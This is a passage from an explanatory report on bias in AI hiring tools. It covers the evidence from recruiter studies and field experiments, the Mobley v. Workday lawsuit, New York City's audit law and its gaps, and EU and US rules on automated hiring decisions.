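| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.85 |

The figure for software alone is calculated as if Jobindex had automatically contacted the candidates at the top of the list. The other two figures are based on the people recruiters actually contacted.

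Recruiters chose whether to use the list, often according to how hard the vacancy looked, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may reflect differences between the vacancies rather than use of the list. The paper gives this difference as 0.063, but its averages imply 0.041. The best evidence comes from the vacancies where recruiters used the list. For those jobs, the software's top candidates had a ratio of 0.71, while the people recruiters contacted had a ratio of 0.85. Both ratios cover the same jobs, so the recruiters must have made the selection more balanced.

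That doesn't necessarily make it fairer. The main ratios compare women and men across the whole database rather than only those qualified for each job, so a period with many engineering vacancies could lower the ratio without anyone discriminating. When Kaya and Bogers looked within each of 87 job categories, men were still over-represented among the people contacted in 74 of them.

### When human review can work as a safeguard

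The recruiters at Jobindex worked under better conditions than the participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues. They looked at about 106 CVs per vacancy, could search for candidates the software had missed, and did not see names. The participants had four minutes to assess five named applicants and could not search for others. These differences might explain why the recruiters reduced the software's bias while the participants copied it, but no study has varied them separately.

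Reviewers also can't help applicants whom AI rejects before a person sees their files. Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. But MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) reports, as WICPA does, that 65% of employers use AI that rejects some candidates before human review, and adds that 39% said it rejects more than a quarter of them. The second survey comes from a company that sells help with résumés, and the two surveys probably asked different kinds of employers. If the true share is close to 65%, reviewers who see only the shortlist would miss much of a model's effect.

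Human review is therefore a poor reason to accept a biased model. It may still reduce bias if reviewers have time, form their own view of the candidates and check some of the people the model rejected. An employer can test whether it does by comparing the impact ratio of the model's recommendations with that of the final decisions.

### AI interviewers with human decision-makers

Field experiments, which randomly assign real applicants to different procedures, avoid many of the problems above. The largest, *Voice AI in Firms* by Jabarian and Henkel (2025), tested an AI that interviews job applicants by voice, and covered 70,884 applications for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. After an initial screening, a human recruiter interviewed some applicants, the AI interviewed others, and a third group could choose either. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview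 and a standardised test.

Applicants whom the AI interviewed got offers 12% more often than the others (9.73% versus 8.70%). They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. The firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. A later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), adds that the people hired were no less productive.

The evidence on bias comes from a survey after the interview, in which 3.30% of applicants interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by a person. This difference is probably not due to chance, but it measures whether applicants felt discriminated against, and the same kind of recruiter judged both groups afterwards. It doesn't show that women and men with equal ability became more likely to get equal decisions.

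The study also covered only one provider and one type of job, which limits how far its results apply. After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory role at the recruitment firm that had supplied the data.

### An AI scorer compared with human evaluators

In a second field experiment, AI scored the interviews. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised real technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They asked most applicants to record answers to five questions. A commercial tool and four professional evaluators then scored the same 1,019 interviews on the same criteria. The tool uses RoBERTa, a much older language model than those behind today's chatbots, and was trained on over 125,000 interviews rated by experts.

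The AI scored women 0.25 standard deviations higher than men on average, while the human evaluators scored them 0.11 lower. The evaluators' gap between women and men narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI scored members of under-represented minorities, who were mostly Black or Hispanic, 0.19 higher than other applicants, while the evaluators scored them 0.14 lower.

These differences changed the shortlists. Men made up 59% of the people who completed an interview, 62.9% of the human evaluators' top quarter and 48.1% of the AI's. Based on these shares, the impact ratio would be about 0.85 for women on the human shortlist and about 0.64 for men on the AI's. An employer that replaced the evaluators with the AI would have more women at the next stage, but could be flagged under the four-fifths rule for its treatment of men.

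The ratios can't show which shortlist was fairer, because women may have given better answers. The AI read only transcripts, while the evaluators watched or listened to the recordings, so an applicant's voice or appearance could have influenced the evaluators' judgments. There were only four evaluators, all from one recruitment firm.

For a more objective measure, Avery and colleagues checked applicants' LinkedIn profiles a year later. An applicant whose AI score was one standard deviation higher was 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the human evaluators' score. When the analysis included both scores, the differences were 6.8 points for the AI score and 0.9 for the evaluators' score.

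This suggests that the AI's scores captured something useful that the evaluators missed, but neither was a good predictor. The AI's score explained about 2% of the variation in who found a new job, and the difference between the AI and the evaluators was only marginally significant for this outcome. Finding a job also doesn't show that someone does it well, and it depends on other employers, who may have biases of their own. The scores predicted success about equally well for men and women, but to tell whether women deserved their higher AI scores, we would also need to know whether women and men with the same score did equally well afterwards.

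### Whether applicants trust AI to treat them fairly

In a survey of 2,918 job candidates by the research firm Gartner (2025), 26% trusted AI to evaluate them fairly, and 52% believed that AI screened their applications. A quarter said they trusted an employer less if it used AI to evaluate them. Burleigh (2026), in *Nearly 4 in 10 job candidates have bailed on a hiring round*, reports that almost 40% of job candidates have left a hiring process because it required an AI interview.

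Applicants are often less reluctant when they face an actual choice. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, 78% of those who could choose picked the AI interviewer, and only 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to it. These numbers don't directly conflict with the survey, which counts anyone who has ever walked away, while the experiment measured a single interview. Participants in the experiment also had generally positive views of AI, and some may have picked it for convenience rather than because they thought it was fairer.

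The interview format may deter applicants more than the use of AI does. In the experiment by Avery and colleagues, 85% of applicants continued when they only had to confirm their interest, 68% when they had a live interview and 40% when they had to record their answers. Telling applicants that AI rather than a person would score the recording lowered completion by about 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In a separate survey experiment with 606 people, participants rated recorded interviews as less fair than live ones (6.6 versus 7.8 out of 10) and expected more competition in them.

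In *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment with real vacancies, only 1,108 of 4,323 applicants completed an AI interview. The interview took 30 to 40 minutes, so the low completion rate may partly reflect its length rather than distrust.

Applicants' perceptions of bias are a poor guide to measured bias, because an applicant sees only one outcome and can't compare it with what someone else would have got. Recruiting Headlines' *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* describes a 2026 survey by the hiring-software company Greenhouse in which candidates reported about as much bias from AI interviewers as from human ones. In the survey, 36% perceived age bias from each, and 27% perceived bias over race or ethnicity. The results of controlled tests, however, range from no detectable racial gap to large ones, depending on the model and the task.

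In the experiment by Avery and colleagues, women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, whether human evaluators or a scoring tool would judge it. Some of the women who did not complete it would have been judged by the tool, which on average scored women higher than the human evaluators did.

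## Court cases, required audits and laws for hiring systems in use

Anyone can test a language model with invented résumés, but few people outside an employer or its software vendor can test the full system that screens real applicants, which also includes the employer's settings, job requirements and cut-off. Outsiders learn about these systems mainly from lawsuits, published audits and regulators, which have so far revealed little. The most prominent US lawsuit over AI hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday*, began in February 2023, and the court has not yet ruled on whether the software discriminates.

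### What the applicants allege

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruiting software since 2017 and been rejected every time. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes one application submitted at 12:55 a.m. and rejected at 1:50 a.m. He says another job he applied for required the same qualifications as the work he was already doing for that company as a contractor.

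Mobley alleges that Workday's software learned from biased data and that some of its assessments screen out people with depression or anxiety. His résumé listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college. Judge Rita Lin found it plausible that software could infer his race and age from these details.

The lawsuit claims disparate impact by race, age and disability, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice disadvantaged people on those grounds. Mobley also claimed intentional discrimination, but Lin dismissed that claim in July 2024 because he had presented no facts suggesting intent, and knowing that a tool has unequal results isn't enough to show it. Mobley can ask to restore the claim if evidence of intent emerges.

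When a judge decides whether to dismiss a case, she assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they could plausibly amount to a violation of the law. Mobley's success at that stage is therefore not evidence that the software is biased.

A hundred rejections are also weak evidence of discrimination by themselves. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), citing Reuters, employers using Workday received over 356 million applications in 2024 and made over 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, someone who applied 100 times would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of getting no offers. Among a million such applicants, nearly 400 would get none. The real number would be higher, because some people have worse chances for reasons unrelated to discrimination.

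### Whether a software vendor can be liable

US employment discrimination law mainly covers employers, and Workday argued that it only sells software. Lin ruled that a vendor can be directly liable as an employer's "agent" if the employer hands it a traditional function such as rejecting applicants.

Her order gives the example of an employer that uses a spreadsheet to remove all applicants over 40. The spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent, because the program played no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools do take part in that decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

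Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that rejects graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers who use it. The lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the rejections to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that, without agent liability, nobody seemed to be liable.

The judge rejected another theory, that Workday is an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself. The *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024) had supported letting the case proceed. The ruling establishes that a vendor can be an agent, but the plaintiffs still have to prove that Workday acted as one.

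### The 2026 rulings and the next hearing

In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim as a group, called a collective. She later ruled that the collective included people whose applications went through HiredScore, a company Workday had bought, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* More than 15,000 people have joined.

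Three more plaintiffs later joined Mobley and added claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. Lin ruled on a challenge to the expanded lawsuit on June 22, 2026. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she made four decisions:

- The California claims can proceed even for applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters.
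- One plaintiff can pursue a claim that the software treats signs such as medical leave as proxies for poor health. HR Dive reports that she has asthma and is a cancer survivor.
- Another plaintiff can't pursue a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.
- The plaintiffs can't argue that Workday is liable because it uses the same tools to hire its own staff. They had not asked permission to add this argument either.

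Two weeks later, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Two federal appeals courts in other regions have held that only existing employees can bring them, so the age claim could fail on appeal even if the software does disadvantage older applicants.

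On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked her to break up the age collective. A hearing on both requests is scheduled for March 9, 2027. A ruling for the applicants would let them sue as a group but would not mean that Workday had discriminated.

### Workday's reply

Workday denies the claims. It told HR Dive that its technology "looks only at job qualifications" and that customers control their own hiring. This doesn't fully answer the allegation about proxies, because the records that software uses to assess qualifications include colleges and gaps in employment.

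Its November filings also argue that the applicants' situations differ too much for a single case. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the main points. The lawsuit concerns three features:

- Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting.
- Spotlight measures how well an application fits a job.
- Fetch finds past applicants who might suit a new vacancy.

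Workday says that two companies built these features using different data, and that each employer chooses whether to switch them on. It also says there is no evidence that the features ever assessed the overwhelming majority of people in the age collective. Of the roughly 600 employers mentioned in the plaintiffs' statements, 112 had enabled one of the features.

If that is correct, many of the rejections could not have come from the disputed tools. The figure of 1.1 billion that Sellers quotes in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026) counts applications rejected "using Workday's software tools", which is not the same as applications rejected by AI.

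Workday makes a weaker argument when it points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had enabled a feature. People who join a lawsuit over a rejection have nearly all been rejected, so their outcomes would look alike even if the software were biased. A better test would compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants at employers with and without the features. Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include age, and that their expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

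### Whether the tools are language models

The lawsuit may reveal little about language models, whatever the outcome. Workday's documentation describes Candidate Skills Match as scoring how similar the skills in an application are to those in a job posting, which software can do with or without a language model.

Spotlight first offered language-model grading in August 2026, when Workday released an optional version in which a language model checks the résumé for each required qualification (Workday, 2026). Candidates who meet all the basic requirements get an A or B, and the rest get a C or D. Employers who don't opt in keep the older method. The applications in the lawsuit cover about six years, so most of them must predate this version.

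### Why the evidence stays private

Lawsuits can force companies to disclose documents, but the results of bias tests may remain secret. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because the company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The data remained protected even though Workday had mentioned the tests publicly (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*).

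The plaintiffs also asked for applicant data belonging to Workday's customers. The judge denied the request because Workday had no right to obtain the data on demand. Some customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Workday did have to provide reports on the make-up of its own workforce, which are much less informative than test results.

Maatman and colleagues, whose firm published the analysis as guidance for companies, advise businesses to have lawyers direct their bias tests. This may encourage more testing, since the results are less likely to be used against the company. It also gives the people with the best data a legal reason not to publish it.

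### Other lawsuits

Some lawsuits target employers instead of vendors, as Employment Law Worldview notes. In *Harper v. Sirius XM*, filed in 2025, an applicant alleges that the broadcaster's screening software discriminated by race, using details such as education and zip code as proxies.

In a January 2026 case, two job seekers argue that scores from Eightfold, the company behind Match Score, count as consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Eightfold disputes this. If the plaintiffs win, applicants could gain the right to see and correct the information behind their scores without having to prove discrimination.

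The clearest public result so far involved a simple rule, not a language model. The EEOC alleged that iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant had noticed the problem after submitting two applications that differed only in birth date and getting an interview only for the one with the later date. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023 without admitting wrongdoing. A subtler bias, such as a few points off a score, would be almost impossible for one applicant to detect this way.

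### What New York City requires

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have the tool independently audited every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates, as DCI Consulting explains in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a simple output such as a score or recommendation, so a language model that rates résumés can be covered. But the output must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city interprets this narrowly to mean that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore decide that its tool is exempt because recruiters treat the score as one factor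 among several.

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the impact ratio from each group's selection rate. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median:

impact ratio = share of the group above the median / share of the highest-scoring group above the median

The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not for age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

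### What reviews of compliance found

Few employers seem to have published audits. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in early 2024 and found 18 audits. Outsiders can't tell whether the other 373 broke the law, since some may not have used AI and others may have decided that their tools were exempt.

The city's enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025, a New York State Comptroller audit called enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had particular trouble when employers neither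 disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

Enforcement may become stricter under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive action, with more money and staff, across the department's work in general, not just on hiring tools.

### What an audit can miss

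The audit method for scored tools compares how often each group scores above the median, so it can miss a large gap near the top. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply, and 306 men and 194 women score above the median. The rates are 51% and 48.5%, so the published impact ratio is 0.95, close to parity. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 75 of them are men, the interview rates are 12.5% for men and 6.25% for women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.50.

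The law sometimes allows an audit to use other employers' data. Such an audit may also miss the effects of context, such as the company descriptions that widened racial gaps in Karvonen and Marks's experiment. An employer could pass an audit and then change its prompt, job requirements or model before the next one is due.

An audit uses the results of real applicants, so it can pick up the overall effect of proxies, such as a college or hobby that the model associates with race. But it can't show which detail caused a gap, or whether that detail was a legitimate qualification. It would miss a penalty for a dialect if few applicants in the sample used it. Gaps can also cancel out when an audit combines results across jobs. Sellers cites Stanford research in which a tool could pass an audit overall while systematically screening out Black applicants.

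*Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight*, published by Workday, reports that an outside firm found no evidence of disparate impact in Spotlight's grades for people who applied to work at Workday between September 2025 and February 2026. The analysis covered New York-area jobs, included only the five job profiles with the most applications, and excluded people who had not stated their race or gender. Workday warns that results may differ at other employers.

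The analysis also ended in March 2026, five months before Workday released the language-model version of Spotlight, so it provides no evidence about how that version treats different groups.

### Rules in the EU and US states

Other laws go further than New York City's, but several have not taken full effect. The main positions in December 2026 are:

| Law | Main requirements for hiring | Position |
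|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Risk management, checks of data for bias, records and human oversight | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 |
| California civil rights rules | No discriminatory automated systems; employers keep records for four years | In force since October 2025 |
| California privacy rules | Notice before use, access to information and, in some cases, a right to opt out | Employers must comply from January 1, 2027 |
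| Colorado AI law | Notices, explanations of unfavourable decisions and a chance of human review | Replacement law due to start on January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | No AI that has a discriminatory effect; notice to applicants and employees | In force since January 2026 |

The EU's AI Act classifies software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to delay the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. EU laws on discrimination and data protection still apply. The Act's ban on most AI that infers emotions in the workplace has applied since February 2025.

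California's civil rights rules make a company's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant to discrimination claims. This gives companies a reason to disclose good results, but the Workday ruling lets them withhold bad ones. California's privacy rules add separate duties. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes the combination as increasingly complex for employers.

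Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators delayed it, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new law focuses more on telling people about automated decisions than on preventing biased ones.

Illinois forbids employers to use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. The ban would cover a model that marked down applicants from mostly Black neighbourhoods, but an applicant would still need some way to find out that this had happened.

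### Federal policy on disparate impact

The US government has largely stopped using disparate impact, the legal theory on which the Workday case depends. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. The EEOC, which had supported Mobley a year earlier, then decided to close complaints based only on disparate impact.

The order did not change the law. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and only Congress or the courts can remove it. Applicants can still sue, but they have to find the evidence and pay for experts themselves. Federal investigators can demand an employer's data before any lawsuit begins, so without them, fewer hiring systems are likely to be examined.

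Another order, from December 2025, directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. It doesn't cancel any state law by itself.

### Whether correcting a bias can be illegal

Treating groups differently to correct a bias can be unlawful in the United States. Since 1991, Title VII has banned employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, because of race, sex or national origin. If a model scores women two points too low, an employer that adds two points to every woman's score takes a serious legal risk, even if the correction is accurate. It is not settled whether a model's rating of a résumé counts as a "test", but even if it does not, the adjustment could still be unlawful as disparate treatment.

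Changing the system for everyone is much safer. An employer can delete names, drop a requirement that doesn't predict performance or choose a less biased model. Employers also have good reason to test a model before it scores any real applicants. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few minority candidates had done well. The court said that employers may consider fairness to all groups when they design a test, but generally can't discard results because of race without strong evidence that keeping them would be illegal.

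Activation editing applies the same formula to everyone, but the size of the edit depends on the race the text suggests. Courts have not yet settled whether this counts as ignoring race or acting on it.

An anti-bias instruction that leads a model to favour Black or female applicants is legally riskier. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that White, male or heterosexual workers don't have to meet a higher standard of proof than other workers in discrimination cases. Many of the gaps found in recent experiments would therefore expose an employer to claims from the groups that models disfavour, including White men.

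### Whether these laws cover biased evaluations of companies

These hiring laws protect job applicants and employees, not companies that a model marks down because of their country. A Kenyan supplier that a model rates below an identical Danish one has no claim under them, and neither does a Chinese manufacturer whose earnings a model gets wrong. The EU AI Act's high-risk category for credit scoring also covers only individuals.

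Other US laws protect some business owners. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers both business and personal loans, and forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex or national origin. A founder could have a claim if a model rejected their loan application because of a foreign-sounding name. The Civil Rights Act of 1866 bans racial discrimination in contracts, which could include supply agreements, but the owner would have to prove that they lost the contract because of race.

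Both laws depend on who the owner is. If a model gives lower scores to all companies based in Nairobi, regardless of who owns them, an owner would have to show that the location was a proxy for race or national origin. Investors are usually free to avoid a country altogether, so even a clear, measurable geographic bias in company ratings may be legal.
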